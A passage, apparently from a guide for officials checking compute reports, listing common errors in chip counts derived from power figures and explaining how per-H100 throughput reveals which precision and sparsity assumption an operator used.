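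| Small model rated above a larger one in the same family | ratings and models out of order in the source table |
| Chip count from power 20–40% too low | average meter reading used as capacity |
| Chip count from power 20–40% too high | power of the whole facility used as IT power |
| Chip count from power about 70% too high | IT power divided by the power of the chip alone |

When several errors would throw the total off by the same factor, dividing the total by the number of chips helps tell them apart. If the result is 3,958 trillion operations per second for each H100, the operator used the sparse 8-bit speed. A result of 1,979 trillion could be either the dense 8-bit speed or the sparse 16-bit speed, so the official has to check the operator's record of assumptions.
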